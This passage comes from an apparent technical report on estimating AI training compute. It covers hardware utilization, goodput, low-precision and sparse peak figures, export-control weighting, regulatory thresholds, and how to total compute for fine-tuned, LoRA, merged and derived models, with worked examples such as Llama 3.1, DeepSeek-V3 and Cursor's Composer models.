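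Failures also take time away from training, and MFU figures often leave this out. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training, about one every 2.8 hours, but still spent over 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call the effect of GPU failures on compute estimates minimal, citing an estimate that they lowered Llama 3's utilization by only 1%. That may hold for well-run clusters, but the study predates the records that the company Reflection published for Beam.

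Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days, and the job had to recover 103 times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a typical restart cost about an hour, including the time that the chips took to return to full speed. The developers report "goodput", the share of elapsed time spent on steps that ended up in the final model. It was 77.0% for the run as a whole and 92.3% in the last part, after they had fixed several problems. Estimates based on elapsed time need this factor too:

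C = chips × elapsed seconds × peak FLOP/s × MFU × goodput

Beam's MFU was 21% in steady running and 18% on average once the slow periods after restarts are included. The chips peak at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so:

6,144 × 21.9 × 86,400 s × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An outsider who knew the chips and the dates and assumed 40% utilization would estimate 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Beam's pre-training. That is 2.9 times too high, and above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

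### Is 30 to 50% a good guess?

Published utilization measurements fall within Epoch AI's usual range for some kinds of run and outside it for others. Utilization was well below the range for the small models in *Mecellem Models* (2026), which a Turkish project adapted to legal text on H100s.

| Run | Utilization | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | 46.2% | 6,144 TPUs |
| *MegaScale*, 2024 | 55.2–59.1% | Speed tests on a 175-billion-parameter model |
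| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 38–43% | Three pre-training set-ups |
| *ALLaM*, 2024 | 43–54% | Reported speed per GPU, divided by the A100's peak |
| *Mecellem Models*, 2026 | 18.7–20.7% | Medians, without pauses for saving and testing |
| *Innata-0*, 2026 | 25.3% or 31.0% | About ten hours of video-model training |
| Beam, 2026 | 18–21% | Pre-training, before the loss from goodput |

The runs from 2022 to 2024 fall inside the range or above it, and most of the 2026 runs fall below it. The runs differ too much in model size, architecture and hardware to show that the industry has become less efficient. PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B are very large dense models. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model on a chip with more than twice the H100's peak, and the Mecellem models have only 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The companies with the largest runs seldom publish their utilization. Epoch AI's study of compute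 growth had utilization estimates for only 22 models, and among those utilization rose slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

Evidence from Nvidia's own clusters also points to lower values. Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of about 20% over two weeks, below the 35 to 50% they consider healthy, though they had MFU figures for only about a fifth of the workloads.

A utilization range of 30 to 50% therefore suits a large dense language model trained by an experienced team. For small models, mixture-of-experts models and very new chips, 15 to 30% is a safer guess. Erben and colleagues use 20 to 60% for language models in general, which would include Beam's utilization at its steady speed but not its average over the whole run.

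Reported utilization can be misleading when contexts are very long. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% in a later stage with 32,000-token contexts and to 7.7% with 512,000-token contexts. Some of that fall is real, but the developers' formula doesn't count attention operations, so the true utilization was probably higher.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

The chip-time and the operation count for Llama 3.1 405B imply a utilization of 35%. Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces, confirms the 30.84 million H100-hours, or about 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. An outsider who had only the chip-hours and assumed 30 to 50% utilization would have estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The midpoint, 40%, gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% above the operation count.

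Meta's own measurements allow a closer check. If its MFU of 41% leaves out interruptions, as seems likely, multiplying it by the 90% of time spent on useful training gives an overall utilization of 37%. A more detailed operation count by Erben and colleagues, which includes attention and the long-context stage, comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP and also implies 37%. The exact match is partly luck, since Meta gives the 90% only as a minimum, but the chip-hours, speed measurements and operation count are consistent with one another.

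The estimate works less well for the smaller models in the family. The card lists 7.0 million GPU-hours for the 70B model and 1.46 million for the 8B. If Meta trained both on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, the implied utilization is 26% for the 70B model and 14% for the 8B model. Smaller models may have run less efficiently, or the listed hours may include other work. Either way, assuming 40% utilization for the 8B model would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.8.

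### Chip time that went to something else

Most errors in the hours make the estimate too high, because it is easy to include time when the chips were not training the model. For instance, the Llama 3.1 model card's total of 39.3 million GPU-hours covers all three models, and using it for the 405B model alone would raise the estimate by 27%.

Counting a whole cluster is a common version of this mistake. Meta's cluster had 24,000 GPUs, but Meta used at most 16,000 for pre-training, so counting all of them would overstate the number used by at least half. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the rest as spares, which ran less important jobs. Calendar dates can similarly overstate training time. Beam's run spanned 21.9 days, but its cluster did other work for 1.7 of them.

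Estimates based on rental or ownership periods can be much further off. If an outsider knew only that Meta had 16,384 H100s available for six months, they would calculate about 72 million GPU-hours, 2.3 times what the 405B model used. At 40% utilization, that comes to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.7 times the operation count. The chips may have sat idle, run experiments or trained other models for more than half of that time. The developer still pays for those hours, so they belong in a cost estimate even when they don't belong in the training compute.

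Logs from the developer solve much of this problem, but not when several programs share a chip, because current tools cannot measure utilization separately for each program (Erben and colleagues). If one program trains on 16-bit numbers and another runs on 8-bit numbers, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's 8-bit peak, which is higher, for all the work, even though the result may be too high.

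Errors in an estimate usually show up as an implied utilization outside the plausible range. For a large language model, an implied utilization of 5% suggests that the hours include idle time or other jobs, or that the estimator used the peak performance for the wrong number format. A value above 60% suggests that some hours are missing or the operation count is too high.

### Which method to trust

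When developers disclose all the inputs, operation counting and the hardware method usually agree. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two estimates differ by at most a factor of two, even when the estimator has to guess some inputs.

An operation count is normally close, but one misread input can make it far too high or too low. For language models, the hardware method is usually less precise but rarely that far off. It tends to overestimate compute, by a factor of up to about three, because the hours usually include time that shouldn't be counted and the usual guesses for utilization are too high for many newer runs.

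Epoch AI avoids the hardware method when it can, but Erben and colleagues recommend it for regulators, who can ask for the utilization instead of guessing it. Companies also tend to regard utilization as less secret than a model's design or the size of its training data. The hardware method automatically counts the compute used by unusual training techniques, as long as they run on the developer's own chips, whereas an operation count needs a new formula for each technique. However, the hardware method cannot show how much of the total went to each technique, which matters if a rule counts some activities and excludes others.

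A hardware estimate is not fully independent of the operation count, even when it uses the developer's measured utilization. MFU is calculated from an operation count, so multiplying it by the chips' peak output returns that same count, including any mistake in it. For the 288-GPU job that Pedersen and colleagues investigated, this method would have given a compute figure about twice too high, even if the developer had logged the hours carefully. Hardware counters avoid this problem, but they also count recomputation and the padding that chips add to fit data into fixed-size blocks. The padding averaged 2 to 3% for large, well-aligned calculations.

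## Counting low-precision and sparse operations

The peak speed in a hardware estimate depends on the number format the developer used. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, which stores each number in 16 bits, and at 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit FP8. Choosing the wrong format can therefore double or halve a hardware estimate, but it doesn't affect an operation count based on model size and tokens. Chip makers' specifications can add another factor of two, because many list speeds that are reached only when half of the model's weights are zero.

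### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

Multiplying shorter numbers takes a smaller circuit and requires moving less data. In *Back to Bits* (2025), which proposes a new unit of computing performance, Hawkins and Vuduc note that an operation on 64-bit numbers needs many more transistors, and therefore more chip area and energy, than the same operation on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia (2022) says that FP8, which it introduced with the H100, halves storage and doubles throughput compared with FP16.

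Few runs use FP8 for everything. The H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds up the products in 16 or 32 bits, and its software chooses between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer. The peak for a mixed run lies between the two listed peaks. If f is the share of operations in FP8:

peak for a mixed run = FP16 peak ÷ (1 − f/2)

With 80% of operations in FP8, an H100's peak is 989 ÷ 0.6, or about 1,650 trillion FLOP/s. Weighting the two peaks by their share of operations gives 1,780 trillion, which is too high because each slower operation takes more time.

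Developers have also begun to train in 4-bit formats. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so these formats give each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in Nvidia's 4-bit format, with accuracy comparable to FP8. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several ways of training medium-sized models in this format and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. If FP4 doubles the peak again, a chip rated at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, like those that trained Beam, would reach 9,000 trillion in FP4. Confusing FP4 with FP16 would then change an estimate by a factor of four.

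### Equal weights or weights by bit length

Most reports of training compute, including Epoch AI's, count every operation as one, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, recommends the same rule in *Measuring Training Compute* and extends it to integer operations. The European Commission's guidelines, in the copy that the trade news site PPC Land (2025) published, state the AI Act's threshold as a number of floating-point operations, without weighting them by precision.

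The Frontier Model Forum justifies equal counting by arguing that the total number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities, though it concedes that the work behind each operation may differ. It offers no data for this claim, but the 4-bit result provides some support. The 4-bit model performed about as well as a model trained in FP8, even though each number had half as many bits. Its training took about 6 × 12 billion × 10 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, if it used all its parameters on every token. Equal counting is also easier, since an outsider can calculate 6ND without knowing the number format of any layer.

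The alternative is to weight each operation by its bit length. The United States does this when it decides which chips need an export licence. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. For the H100:

- FP16: 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830
- FP8: 1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,830

The result is the same for both formats, which is useful for a rule that compares chips. With unweighted speeds, an H100 would look twice as powerful rated in FP8 as in FP16. According to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, exporters add up the TPP of every chip in an item, so a server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 126,600.

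American regulators have changed the weighting several times. Hawkins and Vuduc trace the changes from a 1991 measure with a non-linear adjustment for bit length, through a 2006 measure that favoured 64-bit arithmetic, to TPP in 2022. The first version of TPP used the bit length of the input or the output, whichever was longer, so multiplying 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a 32-bit total could have counted as 32 bits instead of 8. The government soon switched to inputs only. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, rewrote the entry for advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, partly to simplify the calculations.

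Hawkins and Vuduc also argue for weighting on theoretical grounds. They measure an operation by how much information its output can carry about its inputs. Two 8-bit inputs hold at most 16 bits of information and two 16-bit inputs hold at most 32, so the 16-bit operation can convey up to twice as much. TPP only approximates this measure, because the size of the output also limits how much information it can carry. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers and storing the answer in 8 bits conveys less than 8 bits. A more serious problem for estimating training compute is that a model may not benefit from the extra information. If a developer can train equally well with 4 bits, the other 12 bits of an FP16 number add little to what the model learns.

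The two conventions can rank the same pair of training runs in opposite orders. Suppose one developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations in FP16 and another uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ in FP8, each on H100s running at 35% of peak throughput for its format.

| | FP16 run | FP8 run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, counted equally | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations, weighted by bits (FP16 = 1) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| H100-hours | 6.4 million | 4.8 million |

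If all operations count equally, the FP8 run is 50% larger and is the only one above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Weighted by bit length, it is 25% smaller, in line with the chip-time. Weighting therefore suits comparisons of hardware or cost. Equal counting is better for indicating what a model can do, as long as low-precision training continues to match higher-precision results. If developers needed more tokens in FP4 to reach the same accuracy, equal counting would overstate the compute of FP4 models relative to others.

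### Structured sparsity

Structured sparsity is a fixed pattern of zeros in a model's weights. On Nvidia's chips, the pattern is two zeros in every group of four weights. The chip skips the multiplications by zero and finishes in half the time. Nvidia states the speed as if the chip had carried out all four multiplications, although it does no more arithmetic per second than it does without sparsity.

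Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, has a table that lists the H100's peak speeds both ways. It also includes TF32, an older Nvidia format that covers a wider range of values than FP16.

| H100 (SXM version) | Without sparsity (trillion FLOP/s) | With sparsity (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 495 | 989 |
| FP16 | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 |

Each format's figure with sparsity equals the next lower-precision format's figure without it, so "1,979 teraFLOPS" alone could mean FP16 with sparsity or FP8 without. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 for FP16 and 3,958 for FP8, each with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, the documentation for a university cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values are half as high without it. The same page lists a PCIe version of the H100, a card that fits ordinary servers, at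 1,513 teraFLOPS in FP16 with sparsity, or about 756 without. Using the SXM version's 1,979 for PCIe cards makes an estimate 31% too high.

Qualcomm (2025), by contrast, says its figures usually leave out sparsity, and TPP also excludes it. An estimate of training compute should also leave it out unless the developer says it trained with the sparsity pattern, because ordinary training has no fixed zeros for the chip to skip.

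### Whether multiplications by zero count

A chip also performs many multiplications by zero. Some come from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of the model's internal values to zero so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue that developers should count these operations. The hardware carries them out even though they aren't needed in theory, and developers often use dropout and sparsity because they improve the model. More broadly, Casper and colleagues want to stop developers from getting under a legal threshold by leaving out work that they can describe as unnecessary.

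Hawkins and Vuduc would give no credit for multiplying by a zero that is known in advance, because the result conveys no information. They would give credit if the zero merely happens to occur among other values. Their approach has a precedent in supercomputing, where the standard benchmark HPCG counts only operations on non-zero numbers.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, half of them fixed at zero, trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula 6ND gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips multiply by the zeros anyway, Casper and colleagues' rule also gives 6 × 10²⁴, while counting only non-zero operations gives 3 × 10²⁴. If the chips skip every zero in both the forward and backward passes, both approaches give 3 × 10²⁴, the number of operations performed. The makers' convention, which counts the skipped operations, still gives 6 × 10²⁴.

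For training compute, the better rule is to count the operations that the chips perform. Skipped zeros then add nothing to the count, like idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and nobody has to judge which zeros were useful. However, two developers could train identical models and report different totals if only one of them used software that skipped the zeros. A report on a sparse model should therefore state the non-zero parameter count and whether the chips skipped the zeros.

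### DeepSeek-V3 against two peaks

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the format matters in practice. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* cites DeepSeek's work as an example of FP8 training. The model's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by operation count, and DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800-hours, or about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Assuming that the H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100:

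- Against the FP16 peak: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.0 × 10¹⁰ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 33%
- Against the FP8 peak: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.0 × 10¹⁰ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 17%

Both percentages describe the same work in the same time. If most of the arithmetic was in FP8, 17% is closer to the share of the chips' capacity that DeepSeek used. If 80% was in FP8, utilization was 20% of the mixed peak. That is low for a large run but close to the 18 to 21% for Beam, which is also a mixture-of-experts model.

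An outsider who had only the chip-hours would have to choose a peak and guess the utilization. At the usual 40%, the results are:

| Peak assumed | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with the operation count |
|---|---|---|
| FP16, no sparsity | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 times |
| FP8, no sparsity (or FP16 with sparsity) | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 times |
| FP8 with sparsity | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 times |

The last estimate would wrongly put DeepSeek-V3 above the EU's threshold.

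The FP16 peak gives the best estimate even though DeepSeek trained in FP8, because the 40% utilization guess comes largely from runs measured against 16-bit peaks. The published utilization figures for Llama 3.1 405B, ALLaM and Beam all use such peaks. An estimator who switches to the FP8 peak therefore has to lower the utilization by up to half. When a developer reports its own utilization, it is safest to multiply that figure by the peak the developer used to calculate it, even if the chips ran in another format.

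### Spotting a wrong format

When the format is unknown, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic on the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices, if it has them. Otherwise, it assumes ordinary FP16 for models published after 22 June 2017 on chips that benefit from it, and FP32, the 32-bit format, in all other cases. The type of core can matter more than the format. In FP16, an A100 reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s on its tensor cores, four times the 78 trillion it reaches on its general-purpose cores. Epoch AI also reports a fourfold uncertainty for MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100, because its developers gave neither the precision nor the type of core.

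Two estimates that use the same chip-hours and utilization but differ by almost exactly two or four probably assume different formats, or only one of them assumes sparsity. A factor of two can also come from counting a multiply-add as one operation, so the next step is to check the peak each estimator used. Any H100 figure near 3,958 trillion FLOP/s includes sparsity. An FP8 peak for the A100 must be a mistake, because Nvidia introduced FP8 hardware with the H100. The A100 does support an 8-bit integer format, with a listed peak of 624 trillion operations per second.

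When an independent operation count exists, the implied utilization can show that an estimate used the wrong peak. A result above 100% is impossible and often means that the estimator used the FP16 peak for an efficient FP8 run, since 55% of the FP8 peak equals 110% of the FP16 peak. A result below 10% for a large language model can mean that the peak includes sparsity. A result between 15 and 25% could come from a doubled peak, but several mixture-of-experts models and small models have run at that level, so only the developer's statement of the format can show which explanation is correct.

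## Adding up compute for fine-tuned and derived models

Many models start from the weights of an earlier model instead of from random numbers. A developer might continue pre-training an existing model on computer code and then fine-tune it on worked answers, and another company might later fine-tune the result again. The compute of each stage can be calculated from operation counts or chip-hours. Finding the total for a model also requires deciding which stages to include and counting each one only once.

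### Adding the stages

For a model that went through several stages, the total is:

C = C(base) + 6 × N₁ × D₁ + 6 × N₂ × D₂ + …

Each stage has its own N and D. Suppose a developer pre-trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters, continues pre-training it on new data, and then fine-tunes it:

- Base, 16.7 trillion tokens: 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Continued pre-training, 3.3 trillion tokens: 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
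- Supervised fine-tuning, 167 billion tokens: 1 × 10²³ FLOP
- Total: 1.21 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Outsiders often have to guess the token count for fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues took Meta's roughly 9,000 fine-tuning steps and assumed 16,000 examples of 1,000 tokens per step, which gives 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1% of pre-training. The 16,000 is a guess based on the pre-training batch size. If the true number were five times higher, the model's total compute would rise by less than 5%.

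Leaving out the base model's compute is a much larger error. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, has a chart comparing the training compute of several small models, but it counts different training stages for different models. For MiniCPM5 2B, the chart covers only 1 trillion tokens from a middle stage, about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and omits the earlier pre-training. The notes to the chart disclose this, but anyone who copies the numbers without the notes will be comparing totals that cover different stages.

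### Whether the base counts

Erben and colleagues count all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the final model. A derived model's total therefore includes the compute used to train its base model, and the example comes to 1.21 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Including the base model's compute makes sense if the figure is meant to indicate what the model can do, since a small amount of fine-tuning leaves most of the base model's abilities in place.

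Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind open models and datasets that a developer gets for free from others. They argue that open resources are often too poorly documented for anyone to work out their compute, and that they set a floor for what is widely available because anyone can already download them. Under this rule, the example's total is only 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Resources that the developer buys or gets through a partnership still count.

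They suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the six months before work on the new model began. Otherwise a company could publish its half-finished model, download it again and restart the count from zero. If the developer in the example had itself released the base model four months before starting work on the new one, the total would be 1.21 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it had done so eight months before, the total would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times lower for the same training.

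The argument about poor records is weak for well-documented models such as Llama 3.1 405B. The argument about a floor is better, but it concerns how much a developer has added to what the public already had, not how many operations produced the weights. The exemption therefore suits a rule about developers' conduct but not a statement of how much compute a model took. Reporting both the inherited and the added compute avoids the problem.

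In other proposals, the answer depends on the size of the later stages. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They had found that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant performance gain, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4%. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold of one third of the original compute for modified models. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

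With cut-offs like these, whether compute is counted can depend on what a stage is called. In the example, supervised fine-tuning is 1% of the base, so it is left out under the 15% rule. If the continued pre-training also counts as fine-tuning, the added share is 21% and both stages are included. A cut-off also has to apply to all the later stages together. Five successive updates that each add 10% to the running total increase a model's compute by 61%, even though each one is below 15% of its predecessor.

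| Convention | Example total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Whole chain | 1.21 × 10²⁵ |
| Pre-training only, including continued pre-training | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Pre-training of the base only | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Later stages left out if together under 20% of the total | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Open base from another developer exempt | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Open base exempt, but the developer released it recently | 1.21 × 10²⁵ |
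| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1 × 10²³ |

The 20% row comes from Erben and colleagues, who would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. They chose 20% because it is about as large as the error left after averaging the two estimation methods. But measurement errors can go in either direction, while leaving out stages always lowers the total. Here the later stages are 17% of the total, and omitting them moves the model from above the EU's threshold to exactly on it. The AI Act's presumption would then no longer apply, because it covers only models above the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which would allow omitting the supervised fine-tuning but not the continued pre-training.

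### Epoch AI's columns

The example would appear in the "Training compute" column of Epoch AI's database as 1.21 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including the base model's compute. That total already includes the amount in the "Finetune compute" column, so adding the two columns would count the fine-tuning twice.

The correct entry for the second column is less clear in the example. Epoch AI treats a stage as fine-tuning if the developers call it that, or if they unambiguously use a pre-trained model in a distinct phase of training. The entry would probably be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if a different company did the continued pre-training, but it might be 1 × 10²³ FLOP if the base model's own developer did it and described it as pre-training.

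Of the 3,731 models in the database, 709 have a named base model but only 260 have a figure for fine-tuning compute, so the figure is missing for at least 449 derived models.

A third column, "Training time", excludes the time spent training a previously published base model. Checking a derived model's training compute against its chips and hours will therefore give an impossible answer. In the example, the compute covers the whole chain but the hours cover only the last 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a true utilization of 35% would look like 202%.

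### Training only some of the parameters

Developers often save memory by fine-tuning only part of a model. In LoRA, a common method, they freeze the original weights and train small matrices of extra parameters added to them. Putting only the trainable parameters into 6ND underestimates the compute, because the chips still have to run the whole model.

The factor of 6 has three equal parts, and each needs its own parameter count: the parameters used in the forward pass, those the error signal passes back through, and those for which the software calculates an update.

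With LoRA, the forward pass and the backward pass through activations usually cover nearly the whole model, but weight gradients are computed for almost none of it, so training takes about 4N FLOP per token instead of 6N. Erben and colleagues give the same result as (2 × trainable parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D.

Suppose a developer uses LoRA to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, with 0.3% of the parameters trainable. The formula gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4.2 × 10²⁰ for ordinary fine-tuning. Counting only the trainable parameters gives 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is more than 200 times too low.

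Measurements support the two-thirds figure. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares such methods on image data, reports that LoRA took 68% as many operations per epoch as full fine-tuning. Across all the methods, the share of weights trained varied by a factor of 1,000, but the operations stayed between 68% and 151% of full fine-tuning. One method, GPS, changes only 0.3% of the weights but takes as many operations as full fine-tuning, because it calculates updates for every weight and then discards most of them. These figures are per epoch, so a LoRA run that needs 1.5 times as many epochs uses slightly more compute than full fine-tuning.

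Wang and colleagues count only the trainable parameters, then add back some of the compute for the frozen weights. Adding back only the forward pass would give about half the true figure for LoRA, because backpropagation also runs through the frozen layers.

The formula from Erben and colleagues can be too high when all the frozen layers sit below the trained ones, because the error signal stops at the lowest trained layer. If a developer trains only the top tenth of a model, the three parts add up to 2N + 0.2N + 0.2N = 2.4N, while the formula gives 4.2N, which is 75% too high. Similarly, a frozen image network that feeds a language model adds only the compute for its forward pass.

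### Merged and combined models

Some developers average the weights of several models to make one. The averaging takes a trivial number of operations, so only the training matters. Erben and colleagues recommend counting any shared base once and then adding the separate training of each branch. If a developer fine-tunes three copies of a 10²⁵ FLOP base on different data, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP for each, the merged model comes to 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding up the three models' totals would count the base three times and give 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Averaging checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a single run adds almost nothing to that run's compute.

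If the developer keeps the best of the three copies and discards the others, Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would leave out the discarded branches and count 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Casper and colleagues would still count all three, for a total of 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because training several versions and picking one is part of how the developer got the model.

If a developer joins separately trained models and then trains them together, the Frontier Model Forum counts them as one model and adds up all of their training compute, including the joint training. For example, a language model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an image model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP become a single 10²⁵ FLOP model after 10²⁴ FLOP of joint training. A chat model and a safety filter that were never trained together keep their own totals, even if users only ever see them as one product.

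Erben and colleagues also add up separately trained text and image models, but they use a different rule for a model initialised from several others. In their example, a developer combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the largest, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP, because the combination mostly reuses abilities that the parts already had. If the developer trains the combined model further, the Forum's rule gives at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Because they add the parts in one case and take the maximum in the other, the reported figure could also depend heavily on how the developer described the model. The sum is safer because it counts the operations that went into the weights.

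A developer can also enlarge a small trained model and continue training it at the bigger size, which takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76% and want regulators to take it into account. If the small model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the enlarged one another 5 × 10²⁴, the total training compute is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At those savings, training the large model from scratch would have taken between 1.0 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The from-scratch estimates may help predict what the model can do, but they include operations that nobody performed, so developers shouldn't report them as its training compute.

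### Counting a family once

Each model in a family can correctly include the base model's compute in its total, but adding those totals together counts the base more than once. Suppose the developer in the example publishes the base, the fine-tuned model, and a coding version that took 3 × 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning instead of 1 × 10²³. Their totals are 1.0, 1.21 and 1.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which sum to 3.44 × 10²⁵, but the developer used only 1.24 × 10²⁵. To get that figure, an estimator has to count each separate stretch of training once.

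Adding up the compute of checkpoints from one run causes the same error. A run that saves versions at 2, 5 and 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP took 10²⁵ FLOP, not the sum of 1.7 × 10²⁵. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark built from records of many training runs, avoids this by taking only the largest recorded compute figure for each run. This works for a single line of training, but it would undercount a run that split into branches.

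The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers' regulatory reports cover only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. This reduces paperwork but doesn't give the model family's total compute. Casper and colleagues mention regulating developers or whole model families instead of single models, but leave the details open. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* describes a setting that excludes the smaller members of a family from statistics so that one design doesn't dominate a trend. Those smaller models usually have their own training runs, so a total of a company's compute has to include them.

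### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released two coding models in 2026 that started from another company's weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued pre-training it on mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning that updated all the parameters.

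Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor acknowledged the omission after a developer found an internal identifier that pointed to the base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. For Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's own share of the compute at 85%. Using the base model's compute as an estimate for the derived model would therefore give a figure about four times too low for Composer 2 and nearly seven times too low for Composer 2.5.

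Turning the shares into FLOP requires an estimate for the base, and the base is itself a derived model. A blog post by Digital Applied (2026) says that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That covers Kimi K2 but not the further training that turned it into K2.5. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads Cursor's chart as attributing 7.5% of the compute to each of the two Kimi models. If that is right, the further training took about as much compute as K2 itself, and the whole base took 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

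| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute from the base | about 25% | 15% |
| Total, counting only Kimi K2 as the base | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total, counting K2 and K2.5 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Cursor's part, counting only Kimi K2 as the base | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Cursor's part, counting K2 and K2.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

The figures that count both Kimi models are probably more accurate, but they depend on a secondhand token count, a secondhand reading of a chart, and a rounded share. If the base's share of Composer 2 was between 20 and 30%, the total could be 2.0 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

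Cursor hasn't explained what its percentages measure. They could be shares of operations, GPU-hours or money, and they may or may not include the compute used to generate the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Cursor trained on Nvidia's B300 chips with 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. If the percentages are shares of GPU-hours and Moonshot used slower chips, Cursor's share of the operations was higher than stated. Outsiders can't calculate the shares themselves, because the main text of the technical report gives no token totals, chip counts or GPU-hours for Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

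The total for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 is about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the Kimi base is counted once and Cursor trained the two models separately. There is some evidence that it did, since Cursor used a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) for each model's continued pre-training. If Composer 2.5 reused any of the work on Composer 2, the total would be lower.

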